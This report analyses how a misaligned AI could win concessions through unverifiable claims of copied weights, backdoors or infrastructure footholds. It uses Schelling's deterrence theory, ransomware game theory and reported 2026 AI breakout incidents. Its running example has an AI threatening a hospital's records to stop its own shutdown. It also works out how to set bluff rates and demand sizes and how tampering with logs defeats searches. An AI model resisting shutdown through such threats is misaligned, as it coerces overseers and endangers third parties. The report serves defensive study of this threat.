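# Coercive leverage from uncertainty about what a misaligned AI controls

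## What it means to coerce through doubt

Coercion through doubt is the use of a threat that its target can neither confirm nor rule out. It matters in AI safety because a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might win concessions this way without ever showing that it can do harm. Suppose a developer plans to shut such a system down on Friday. On Wednesday the system tells its operators that a copy of it is already running on servers outside the company and will wipe a hospital network's records unless the company cancels the shutdown. The engineers search for the copy and don't find it, but they discover that the logs of outgoing traffic are incomplete for one week. They think a proper search would take a month, and they have only two days before the shutdown.

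No published work appears to address an AI that bluffs about hidden capabilities. The nearest arguments come from deterrence theory, research on ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and computer security. These fields developed to deal with human opponents, so an argument that holds for a kidnapper or a rival state may not apply to an AI.

### The defender and the three claims

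The *defender* is whoever must respond to the threat. In the example this is the developer, but it might also be a power grid operator or a government. The *claimed capability* is the means of harm that the AI says or hints it has. If the AI does not have it, the threat is a *bluff*. The AI's *leverage* is the largest concession a defender would rationally make rather than choose another response. Other responses include *precautionary measures*, which are costly steps, such as a shutdown or a rebuild, that a defender takes because it cannot rule out that the AI has compromised a system.

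Three claims look especially useful to an AI in this position. It may say that it has copied its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so developers worry about *exfiltration*, the unauthorized copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. The AI may say that it has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden feature in software or another model that gives access or changes behavior when triggered. Or it may say that it has a *foothold* in infrastructure, ongoing unauthorized access to the computers that run, for example, a payment system.

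An intruder would hide any of these, so a search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. A backdoor or a foothold sits in machines that the defender, or someone the defender can contact, owns and could replace. But a copy of the weights could be anywhere, and the developer's own systems will show at most a trace of the copying.

Saying that an AI "threatens" people need not imply malice. *The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), by a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that only humans go rogue, and that software will try every option that serves its objective if developers do not specify what it may do. That may be right about who is to blame, but it makes little difference to operators who have received a threatening message and cannot rule the threat out because their logs have a gap.

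### Taking, threatening and merely possibly threatening

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Success in taking depends on the other side's strength. Coercion works on the other side's wishes, so the victim must have something to lose and be able to avoid losing it by giving way. A bargain must also be possible, which means that conceding must be less bad for the victim than suffering the harm.

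Force can achieve only what requires no cooperation. The AI in the example has to discuss Friday's shutdown with people because they own the machines and pay for the power. It would not have to if it had its own hardware, electricity and income. Its need to bargain should make the operators a little suspicious, because if a copy really is running safely elsewhere, it is unclear why the original cares so much about the shutdown. The copy might be short of computing power, or the system might value this particular instance, but the demand fits a bluff at least as well.

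A threatener can remove doubt about its power to do harm by demonstrating it. Schelling notes with regret that people often show their power to hurt by using some of it. Sometimes a display of knowledge is enough. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulation in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The executive would have known at once that the model had true information, though he could still have doubted that it would carry out the threat.

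The Wednesday message includes no demonstration, and Schelling's account allows for that. He describes latent violence as violence that can still be withheld or inflicted, or that the victim *believes* can be. A bluff therefore coerces as well as the truth does if the defender believes it. The lack of proof also doesn't establish that the AI is bluffing. To prove that it has a foothold, an intruder normally has to reveal something about where it is, and the defender can then close it. So an AI with a real capability may prefer to show nothing, just as an AI with none may.

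A threat can also be empty because whoever made it would not carry it out. *Nations have been known to bluff* (Isegoria, 2026) reproduces a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling insists that deterrence concerns intentions as well as capabilities, and notes that states have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds. The operators could be sure the copy exists and still doubt that it would act on Friday, since wiping the hospital's records would not bring the original back.

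### Making someone refrain, making someone act

Schelling calls a threat meant to keep someone from starting something *deterrence*, and he coined the word *compellence* for a threat meant to make someone do something. *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, explains that the difference lies mainly in who has to move first. If I park my car in front of yours, you decide whether we collide. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange.

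"Do not shut me down" is a deterrent demand, while "Give me another thousand processors" is a compellent one. Schelling adds that a threat meant to stop something already under way is partly compellent, so the Friday case falls somewhere between the two. The company can satisfy the AI by doing nothing if it has only discussed a shutdown, but somebody has to turn off the timer if it is already running.

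Several of Schelling's points about compellence suggest that an AI will gain less from doubt when it wants someone to act than when it wants them to do nothing. A demand to do nothing is clear, but a demand to cooperate leaves open how much and for how long. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the victim enough time to comply, but not so much that they don't have to. A hidden capability narrows the range of workable deadlines further, because the victim can use any extra time to search for it. The AI in the example benefits because its deadline is two days and a search would take a month. If the deadline were a month and the search took two days, its message would mostly help the engineers know what to look for.

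Compliance with a compellent threat is also conspicuous. If a company hands over a thousand processors, it has plainly submitted, and it must consider how its staff, its regulators and any other AI system that learns of the episode will interpret that. By contrast, a company that postpones a shutdown can call it a scheduling decision, and may even believe that explanation.

A threat also depends on *assurance*, the defender's grounds for believing that conceding will prevent the harm. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a choice only if it carries the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers find assurances troublesome when their threats are compellent. To make a believable promise not to demand more after the first concession, they more or less need a long record of keeping such promises.

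A misaligned AI has no such record, and its position is worse than the blackmailer's in at least one respect. The system that sends the message may not control the copy, so the copy may not keep the sender's promises. Cancelling Friday's shutdown also leaves the copy in place, where it can support another demand on Monday. A bluffer can keep its promises most easily, because it has no real threat to carry out. No harm follows the concession, and the defender may mistake this for good faith.

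In a footnote on vague threats, Schelling admits that he tried to keep his children in order by warning that he would get angry, without saying what would follow. This made some impression on one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Similarly, if the operators conclude that the copy will do its damage whatever they decide, the threat gives them no reason to give way.

### Doubt without a lie

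The AI can benefit from uncertainty without making a false statement. It could truthfully say that the company cannot show that no copy exists. It could hint at a threat by asking whether anyone has considered how the shutdown might affect systems elsewhere. It could also say nothing and let the company reason from the known capabilities of such systems.

Schelling writes that when American forces took Mexico City in 1847, they did not have to tell the Mexican government what they could do to the capital, because the government had watched the bombardment of Vera Cruz a month earlier. An AI might similarly get its reputation from intrusions that other systems carried out without its involvement.

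People can suspect a hidden AI even when no AI has asked for anything. In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed "SI", superintelligence, could be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. The episode suggests that a senior official will repeat the idea of a hidden AI on very little evidence, and that people would have listened to an AI that falsely claimed to have caused the outages. It is not evidence of leverage, because nobody conceded anything.

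Schelling allows that a threatener may stay vague to make an opponent anxious or to leave the opponent's defenses less prepared. But a threatener who wants some particular behavior has to communicate what it is. An AI that keeps quiet might still make its developer hesitate over a shutdown, since the developer can guess that it would rather keep running, but it is hard to see how it would obtain a thousand processors without asking for them.

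### Give ground, or shut down and rebuild?

On one view, the operators in the example have to give in. No search will prove that the copy is absent, the harm to the hospital would be grave, and keeping a machine on for another week would do almost no harm. A small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a small certain loss. Shutting down the machine also would not affect the copy, and refusing may trigger it. This view implies that the AI can demand more when the defender knows less, and that it hardly matters whether the AI lied.

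The opposing view is that the company should shut the system down because it sent the message. Whether or not the copy exists, the operators have learned that this system will threaten a hospital to get its way, and leaving it on gives it time to make a false claim true. Schelling points out that an enemy who expects an attack in any case has even more reason to move first. So the company should cut the system off, warn the hospital to protect its records, search for the copy, and rebuild whatever it cannot trust, and an AI that expected this response would have done better not to make the threat.

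The case for giving way rests on uncertainty about what will happen if the operators refuse, but they also cannot rule out that the copy will act after they concede. They should weigh how much conceding changes the chance of harm. Where they have little assurance that the copy will hold back, that change may be small even if the copy is real. The case for shutting down also has a weakness, because it assumes that the precautions are effective and practical. Rebuilding the company's data center does nothing to a copy on a stranger's servers, and no government will switch off a power grid for a month because of one message. Shutting down and rebuilding therefore looks strongest as a response to claimed backdoors and footholds in systems that the defender owns and can do without for a while, and weaker as a response to a claimed copy of the weights.

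### Break-ins, breakouts and escapes

How seriously a defender should take a claim also depends on what AI systems have already done. Reports have often used "escape" for different kinds of events, which Oliver Sourbut (2026) sorts into four types in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. A *break-in* is unauthorized access to somebody else's system, through technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. In a *breakout*, the AI gets out of the environment meant to contain it, typically a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the wider internet. In a *full escape*, the AI would be running where its developer could not switch it off. In *insider infiltration*, it would work against an organization from within. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that break-ins and breakouts had happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far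 off.

An AI model can break into outside systems without first escaping a closed test environment. Wall Street Journal journalists point out in Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* (2026) that in many of that summer's cases the testers had given the models internet access. Micah Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude reached the production systems of three real organizations. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines, which left Claude connected with no barrier to get past.

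Miner also describes an intermediate case. The firm Pillar Security found that an AI coding assistant could stay inside its sandbox and write a file that a trusted program outside would later run. Evidence that an AI stayed in its sandbox would therefore not settle a claim that it had planted a backdoor.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the model repository Hugging Face, but they did not fully escape. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* (2026) notes that they earned no money and bought no computing power, and that OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its monitoring flagged them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), goes further, saying that OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control"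 for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A breakout might meet that test for some days even if no copy of the model ends up beyond the developer's reach.

The three claims are therefore not equally plausible at the outset. AI systems have already gained footholds in other companies' networks, so an AI that claims to have one is describing something with precedent. According to Sourbut, however, no AI system had yet set up a copy of itself on outside servers as of October 2026. The operators in the example, whose AI claims to have done this, may reasonably start out more skeptical, although the gap in their logs remains.

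## When doubt alone makes conceding worthwhile

A defender who thinks an AI is probably bluffing may still be better off conceding, much as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Whether conceding is better depends on what the defender would give up, how much danger that would remove, and what else the defender could do.

The model below, which is original to this report, quantifies that choice. The closest published work, *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020), analyzes a victim whose files a hacker has already locked. The victim cannot tell whether the hacker is genuine and will release the files for a ransom, or is fake and will take the money and do nothing. It can abandon the files, pay, hire technicians to crack the encryption, or restore a backup if it has one. This victim knows the harm is real and doubts only whether paying will undo it,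 whereas a defender facing an AI's unproven claim also has to wonder whether the AI can do any harm at all.

### The cost of each response

Suppose an AI tells a payments company that it has a foothold in the company's network and will corrupt the account records unless the company meets a demand. Let *p* be the probability that the foothold is real and *L* the loss if the AI uses it. If the foothold is real, the AI uses it with probability *r* after a refusal and *s* after a concession.

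A company that refuses faces an expected loss of *prL*. If it concedes, it bears the cost *C* of whatever the AI wants and still faces an expected loss of *psL*. It can also refuse and rebuild the network as a precaution, which costs *K* and removes a share *e* of the expected loss from refusing.

This example uses illustrative figures, not estimates: *p* = 5 per cent, *L* = $10 billion, *r* = 0.6, *s* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9.

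| Response | Expected cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | *prL* | $300 million |
| Concede | *C* + *psL* | *C* + $100 million |
| Rebuild, if *K* = $50 million | *K* + (1 − *e*)*prL* | $80 million |
| Rebuild, if *K* = $400 million | *K* + (1 − *e*)*prL* | $430 million |

Conceding is better than refusing only if *C* is below the refusal limit, *p*(*r* − *s*)*L*, and better than rebuilding only if *C* is below the precaution limit, *K* + *pL*[(1 − *e*)*r* − *s*]. The AI's leverage is the smaller of the two limits, or zero if the smaller is negative.

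The refusal limit in the example is $200 million. Multiplying 5 per cent by $10 billion would give the board a limit of $500 million, but that would be right only if the AI were certain to strike after a refusal and certain not to after a concession.

If the rebuild costs $50 million, the precaution limit is minus $20 million. The company should not concede even if the AI asks for something worthless, because conceding leaves an expected loss of $100 million, while rebuilding costs only $80 million in total. If the rebuild costs $400 million, the precaution limit is $330 million, so the refusal limit applies and the AI's leverage is $200 million. When the rebuild cost *K* is between $70 million and $270 million, each $1 million the company cuts from it reduces the AI's leverage by $1 million.

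The company might also both concede and rebuild, for instance by postponing a shutdown while engineers replace the machines. Alongside the $50 million rebuild, a concession that cost up to $20 million would still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the small risk that the rebuild leaves. This assumes that the AI doesn't notice the rebuild, or doesn't mind it.

### What a concession buys

The term *r* − *s*, the *assurance gap*, is the easiest to overlook. It is the amount by which conceding lowers the chance that the AI uses a capability it really has. If the AI is as likely to strike after a concession as after a refusal, the gap is zero and the company should concede nothing, even if the foothold is real and the damage would be terrible.

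Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars of international relations have focused on whether threats are credible and neglected whether promises of restraint are. In their account, the target of a threat considers how likely the other side is to follow through if the target resists, which is *r*, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. The second likelihood affects both *s* and *C*, because a company that expects another demand next week should count that demand as part of what it loses by conceding today.

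Power has a mixed effect on the gap. Cebul and colleagues reason that a stronger challenger is more likely to carry out its threats but also more likely to make further demands. They tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to respond to an imagined confrontation with China, varying China's military strength and whether it had kept to an earlier settlement. Greater strength made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a history of restraint made the assurances more credible. This is only survey evidence about a state, but the reasoning also applies to an AI that demonstrates a deep foothold. Doing so raises *p* but also gives the company a reason to expect more demands.

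*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts a model of kidnapping to ransomware and reaches a similar result. The most profitable ransom shrinks in proportion to the chance that the victim loses the files even after paying. If that chance is one in four, the ransom falls by a quarter. The ransom falls to zero if the victim sees no risk that the criminal will destroy the files after a low offer. The criminal therefore does best by being tough on those who refuse and fair to those who pay, which in the terms used here means a high *r* and a low *s*.

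It isn't obvious why a misaligned AI would fit that description. If corrupting the records would serve its aims anyway, it may do so even after a concession, which makes *s* high. If the attack would only expose the foothold, the AI may not carry it out after a refusal, which makes *r* low. The gap between *r* and *s* is wide only if the AI has a reason to punish refusal and no other use for the damage. An AI that expects to make many threats might have such a reason, but the company has to judge whether this one does.

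### When a search finds nothing

The company will probably look for the foothold before it answers. Suppose the search finds a real foothold with probability *a* and never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the foothold exists falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *pa*).

Suppose 1,000 companies receive the same message and 50 of them have an intruder. A search with *a* = 0.9 finds 45 of the 50 intruders and misses five. It also finds nothing at the 950 companies without an intruder, so 955 companies get a clean result, and five of those still have an intruder. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of an intruder from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the refusal limit from $200 million to about $21 million.

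A clean search always leaves the company better off, but it can increase the AI's leverage. Before the search, the AI had no leverage because the company would have rebuilt for $50 million. Afterwards, the danger is too small to justify that expense, and the company would do better to concede something worth less than $21 million than to refuse outright.

Searching again helps only if the next search can find what the last one missed. If each search independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding a foothold that exists, two clean results bring *p* down to about 0.05 per cent. But if the engineers missed the foothold because it is in a kind of device that their software cannot inspect, running the same software again will leave *p* at about 0.5 per cent.

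Searchers made this kind of mistake after an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, recount how the French authorities called them in after two years of unsuccessful searching. Earlier searchers had listened for the aircraft's sonar beacons. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that they seem to have covered the crash site but heard nothing, because the beacons had failed. If the later team had ruled out that area as already searched, it would not have found the wreck. Instead, it used a probability map that accounted for the earlier searches, and found the wreck after a week of undersea searching. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that the right inference from the silence was that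 either the beacons had failed or they were working and the searchers had missed them.

An AI could also create the blind spot itself. *a* measures how well the search works when the foothold is real, and an AI with a real foothold may be able to alter the logs or the scanning software. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it has made the tools unable to detect it, *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and a clean search lowers *p* only to about 1.5 per cent. Repeating the search with the same tools, however many times, cannot lower *p* below about 1 per cent, which leaves a refusal limit of about $42 million.

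Even a small doubt about a method can matter a great deal when people rely on repeating it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examined archaeological and legal evidence and the numerical tests that cryptographers use to check for prime numbers. It found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that some analyses of the cryptographic tests had underestimated the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2^80. The payments company would probably gain more from a search with different tools, run from machines that the AI could never reach, than from many repeats of the original search.

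### A threat that comes with proof

In one kind of extortion on Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions without a central operator, the extorter can remove nearly all of this doubt. Computers called validators check and vote on transactions. Each validator's owner deposits a stake, typically 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the network destroys part of it, or "slashes" it, if the validator appears to act maliciously. A validator's signing key has to stay online, but the owner can keep the withdrawal key somewhere safer. A thief who has only the signing key can't take the stake but can get it slashed.

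Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, work out what such a thief could demand. The thief proves possession of the key by using it to sign a text that both sides know, and the owner checks the signature. That makes *p* equal to 1. The proof doesn't weaken the thief's position, because withdrawing the validator takes the owner at least about 27 hours, and the thief can trigger slashing in the meantime.

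The thief can also assure the owner that paying will prevent slashing by using a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that makes payments automatically. The owner deposits the ransom with the contract, which pays the thief only if the validator leaves the network unslashed and otherwise returns the money. Departure is public and irreversible, so *s* is close to zero. The value of *r* is less certain because the thief may not carry out the threat if slashing costs them anything, but Bhudia and colleagues expect the reward for reporting a malicious validator to cover that cost. The owner will then pay at most the slashing penalty minus the cost of raising and transferring the money. The refusal limit gives the same answer apart from the cost of raising and transferring the money, since *p*(*r* − *s*)*L* equals *L* when *p* and *r* are 1 and *s* is 0.

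The same paper describes a weaker scheme, in which the owner pays the thief to leave a working validator alone. The thief can never prove that it has deleted the key, so the contract can't make payment depend on deletion. It can cover only a fixed period, after which the thief can make another demand. Similarly, an AI that claims to hold a copy of its weights might find a way to prove that it has the copy, but deletion would be as hard to prove as it is for the key, so a contract couldn't make payment depend on it either.

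Since the size of the ransom depends on the penalty, Bhudia and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty's fixed part for small owners. Ethereum's developers later made a similar change for a different reason. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* (2026), they cut the initial penalty from 1/32 of a validator's balance to 1/4,096 to avoid punishing large validators disproportionately. For a stake of 32 ether, the initial penalty fell from one ether to less than a hundredth of one, though further penalties can follow.

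### Guesses, catastrophes and other people's money

One objection to the model is that nobody can measure *p*. There is no record of AI threats that shows how many were real, and *p* depends partly on how often an AI with no capability would send the same message. Fang and colleagues find that fake ransomware may be more common than people expect because it can be so profitable. If one engineer estimates *p* at 0.5 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the refusal limit is $20 million by the first estimate and $800 million by the second.

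The company can calculate how likely the foothold would have to be for a given demand to be worth meeting. A concession that costs $50 million beats refusal only if *p* exceeds 1.25 per cent, and people who cannot agree on a value for *p* may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

When a good precaution is available, the company may not need to estimate *p*. With a $50 million rebuild, the AI's leverage peaks at about $37 million, when *p* is a little under 1 per cent. At lower probabilities conceding is worth less, and at higher ones rebuilding is the better use of the money. The peak equals *K*(*r* − *s*)/(*er*), which contains neither *p* nor *L*, so the AI cannot raise it by making its claim more convincing or more frightening. Leverage has this ceiling only while *s* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, meaning that conceding leaves more danger than rebuilding.

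A claimed copy of the weights can make that condition fail, because a rebuild would hardly affect the copy. If *e* is 0.1 rather than 0.9, the AI's leverage is $200 million even when the rebuild costs only $50 million, and it keeps rising with *L*. If *L* were $1 trillion, the leverage would be about $17 billion. That is the precaution limit, which applies because it is lower than the refusal limit of $20 billion.

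An AI can claim a large catastrophe as easily as a small one, so a defender who keeps *p* fixed as the claims grow will concede the most to whichever system claims the largest loss. The relevant *p* is the probability that the AI can cause a loss of that size, which should usually fall as the claimed loss rises. The assurance gap also needs more care when the stakes are this high, because handing over a thousand processors might make an attack more likely or more damaging. In that case, a larger *L* strengthens the argument for refusing.

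The model also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $500 million, but a company that the larger loss would bankrupt would consider the gamble worse. It would rationally pay more than $200 million to reduce its danger, though this need not increase the AI's leverage. In the example, the chance of an attack is 3 per cent if the company refuses, 1 per cent if it concedes, and 0.3 per cent if it rebuilds its systems to prevent the attack. If the company weighs the loss three times as heavily and the rebuild costs $400 million, the refusal limit rises to $600 million but the precaution limit falls to $190 million. The most the AI can extract therefore falls slightly, from $200 million to $190 million, because a company that fears the loss more places more value on the rebuild, which is its safest option.

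The calculation also assumes that whoever decides bears the loss. If customers and other banks would suffer nine-tenths of the damage, a company that counts only its own share has a refusal limit of $20 million, and may refuse a demand that society would be better off meeting. An executive who expects to be fired after a disaster but not criticized for a quiet concession is likely to concede too readily. Insurance further complicates the choice. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, identifies ways a policy can encourage or discourage payment.

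Conceding can also harm people who have no part in the decision. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* points out that when organizations pay, they give attackers a reason to strike them and others again. *C* should include the harm from those later attacks. A company will concede too readily if it leaves that harm out, or if it treats an AI's first demand as though no other AI could learn from the result.

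### Paying without conceding

An AI can cost a defender a lot of money even when the defender refuses its demand. If a rebuild costs $50 million, the company is right to refuse and rebuild, and it spends that money whether or not the foothold exists. Rebuilding is cheaper than refusing without rebuilding whenever *K* is less than *eprL*, which in the example means whenever *p* is above roughly 0.9 per cent. The company could therefore be 98 per cent sure that the message is false and still be right to replace its network.

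Leverage as defined here excludes this expense because the AI does not receive the money. But some systems may aim to cause disruption, for instance to keep engineers from other work or to delay a product. Ten false claims about ten separate networks could cost the company $500 million if it judged each one plausible enough to act on. Similarly, Cartwright and colleagues expect ransoms to be a fairly small part of the total cost of ransomware, with most of it going to preventing and dealing with attacks.

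## Bluffing as a signaling game

How often AIs bluff should depend on how often their threats work. If defenders usually concede, more AIs will bluff. But then most threats are empty, and defenders should concede less. A *signaling game* models this kind of circular dependence. One party knows its own type and sends a message, and the other responds without knowing that type. In the textbook example, a job applicant knows how able she is, while the employer sees only her years of schooling.

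The game below is new but uses standard methods. It involves the payments company from the earlier examples, and its figures are still illustrative.

### Who knows what, and who loses what

An AI either has a foothold in a company's network or is *empty-handed*. The AI knows which, but the company doesn't, and before any message arrives it puts the probability of a foothold at *p*. The AI then either stays silent or threatens to corrupt the account records unless the company gives it something that costs *C*. If threatened, the company concedes or refuses.

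| After a threat | Company concedes | Company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a foothold | AI gains *g*; company loses *C* + *sL* | AI loses *h*; company loses *rL* |
| AI is empty-handed | AI gains *g*; company loses *C* | AI loses *b*; company loses nothing |

Here *g* is the value of the concession to the AI. Both sides get a payoff of zero if the AI stays silent. An empty-handed AI loses *b* if its threat fails, perhaps because its operators retrain it or shut it down sooner. An AI with a foothold loses *h* if its threat fails.

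The company decides after it has seen the threat, so it needs the probability that an AI *which has threatened it* has a foothold. Call this μ. (The earlier cost comparison began at this point, and its *p* is μ here.) Conceding is cheaper than refusing when μ is above

μ* = *C* / ((*r* − *s*)*L*).

With *L* at $10 billion, *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.2, (*r* − *s*)*L* is $4 billion. A demand that costs $1 billion gives a μ* of 25 per cent. If the demand cost more than $4 billion, μ* would be above 100 per cent and the company should refuse it even if the AI had proved its threat.

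The table treats *r* and *s* as fixed, although an AI with a foothold chooses whether to strike. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of what might drive that choice. It adapts a model of a hostage taker by the economist Reinhard Selten. The extorter sometimes walks away from a low offer, and is more likely to do so the lower the offer is, because accepting it would invite low offers from later victims. An offer of nothing always ends the talks. Ryan and colleagues think this is realistic for a gang that only has to withhold a decryption key, whereas a hostage taker might shrink from killing even if offered nothing. An AI that would expose its foothold by using it is probably closer to the hostage taker.

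*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after payment. Releasing a victim's files costs a gang slightly more than deleting them, so a gang with no reputation to protect deletes them whether or not the victim pays. The victim therefore never pays. In the terms used here, the assurance gap is zero, so bluffing is pointless. Everything below assumes that the gap is positive.

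### When a threat costs nothing to make

Suppose first that *b* is zero, so an empty-handed AI loses nothing by bluffing. Economists call messages of this kind *cheap talk*. Both kinds of AI want a concession, so an empty-handed AI will copy any wording that works, and the company soon learns nothing from the wording. The encyclopedia entry *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a *babbling equilibrium* as one in which the sender's message does not depend on its type and the receiver's response does not depend on the message. If *p* is 5 per cent and μ* is 25 per cent, the company ignores every threat.

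Cheap talk can convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. The sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band contains the truth, which is vague but still informative. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver who want the same thing can share everything, while talk in a zero-sum game conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that informal talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

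The company and an AI with a foothold may both prefer a concession to an attack. This shared interest doesn't help them, because an AI without a foothold will claim it too, even though it can't attack.

Liars often face a penalty, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie. The Ethereum thief who proves possession of a signing key is at the verifiable end. An AI's threat lies somewhere between the two ends, and *b* gives its position. If a developer will delete an AI on Friday whatever it says, the AI has almost nothing to lose by lying, so its threat is close to cheap talk. An AI that expects years of further use has more to lose.

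### How often to bluff, how often to concede

In an *equilibrium*, neither side would do better by changing its own behavior, and the company's beliefs match what AIs actually do.

In a *separating* equilibrium, the two types behave differently, so a threat proves the capability. Such an equilibrium cannot hold here because if only AIs with footholds made threats, the company would concede to all of them, and any AI without a foothold could gain *g* by making a threat too.

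In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types of AI do the same thing. If every AI threatens, the company learns nothing from a threat, so μ equals *p*. When *p* is above μ*, the company always concedes, so every AI keeps threatening. When *p* is below μ*, the company refuses, and the empty-handed AIs stop threatening because each loses *b* by doing so.

That leaves a *mixed* equilibrium for the case where *p* is below μ*. AIs with footholds always threaten, empty-handed AIs threaten with some probability β, and the company concedes with some probability γ. An empty-handed AI will bluff only some of the time if bluffing and silence pay equally well, which requires γ*g* = (1 − γ)*b*. So

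γ = *b* / (*g* + *b*).

The company, for its part, will concede only some of the time if conceding and refusing cost it the same, which requires μ to equal μ*. By Bayes' rule μ is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)β). Setting this equal to μ* and solving for β gives

β = *p*(1 − μ*) / (μ*(1 − *p*)).

Let *p* be 5 per cent and μ* 25 per cent, and suppose an AI gains four times as much from a concession as it loses from a failed bluff, so that *g* = 4*b*. Among 1,000 companies, 50 have an AI with a foothold. All 50 of those AIs make threats, as do about 150 of the 950 without a foothold, or roughly 16 per cent. A quarter of the 200 or so threats are therefore real. The companies concede to one threat in five, which makes about 40 concessions, and on average 30 of those go to bluffers.

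The companies do no better than if they had refused every threat. Refusing all 200 costs $300 billion in expected attacks, or $300 million per company. Conceding to all 200 also costs $300 billion, with $200 billion in concessions and $100 billion in attacks that happen anyway. The bluffers break even too, since their gains from successful threats equal their losses from failed ones.

A bluffer would do better to ask for less. If the demand costs the company just under $200 million, μ* falls below 5 per cent and the company concedes to every AI that makes the demand, whether or not it is bluffing. The refusal limit is therefore the same as in the earlier cost comparison. An AI that understands the game will tend to make modest demands that a company routinely meets, rather than one enormous demand that usually fails. This works only if AIs with footholds ask for the same amount, because if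 only bluffers made small demands, the company would know that a small demand was a bluff.

AIs need not choose at random whether to bluff if they differ in ways that outsiders can't see. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) make this argument about states that may or may not build weapons in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, in answer to the objection that states are unlikely to decide such things at random. The 16 per cent of empty-handed AIs that bluff may be those with the least to lose. The company can't tell which AIs these are, so it sees only the overall rate.

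### When an AI with a foothold prefers to threaten

The derivation assumed that AIs with footholds always threaten, which they do if γ*g* is at least (1 − γ)*h*. Substituting the equilibrium value of γ reduces this condition to *h* ≤ *b*, meaning that refusal hurts an AI with a foothold no more than it hurts a bluffer.

It isn't clear that this condition usually holds. An AI with a foothold can still use it after a refusal, and if the AI gains from the attack, *h* is small or even negative. But the AI has also told the company that there is something to find, and a search could remove its foothold, whereas a bluffer has none to lose.

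There is also an equilibrium in which no AI ever threatens, because the company is known to treat any threat as a bluff. It rests on an arbitrary belief about a threat that is never made. Game theorists often test such beliefs with the D1 criterion, due to Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, which attributes an unexpected move to the type with the most reason to make it. Which type that is depends on the same condition as before. If *h* is less than *b*, it is the AI with a foothold, so the company should take the threat seriously and the equilibrium fails. If *h* is greater than *b*, the threat most likely comes from a bluffer, and the company is right to ignore it.

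### Why punishing failed bluffs may not reduce them

In this model, harsher punishment doesn't make bluffing less common. Suppose developers announce that any AI caught making an empty threat will lose twice as much as before, so that *b* rises from a quarter of *g* to half of it. γ then rises from one in five to one in three, but 16 per cent of empty-handed AIs still bluff, because the formula for β doesn't contain *b*.

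The harsher penalty deters bluffers at first. Threats become more likely to be real, so companies concede more often. This makes bluffing attractive again, and bluffers return until a quarter of threats are real, as before. The only lasting change is that companies now concede to about 67 of the 200 threats. AIs with footholds gain the most, because the penalty does not apply to them and companies believe them more readily.

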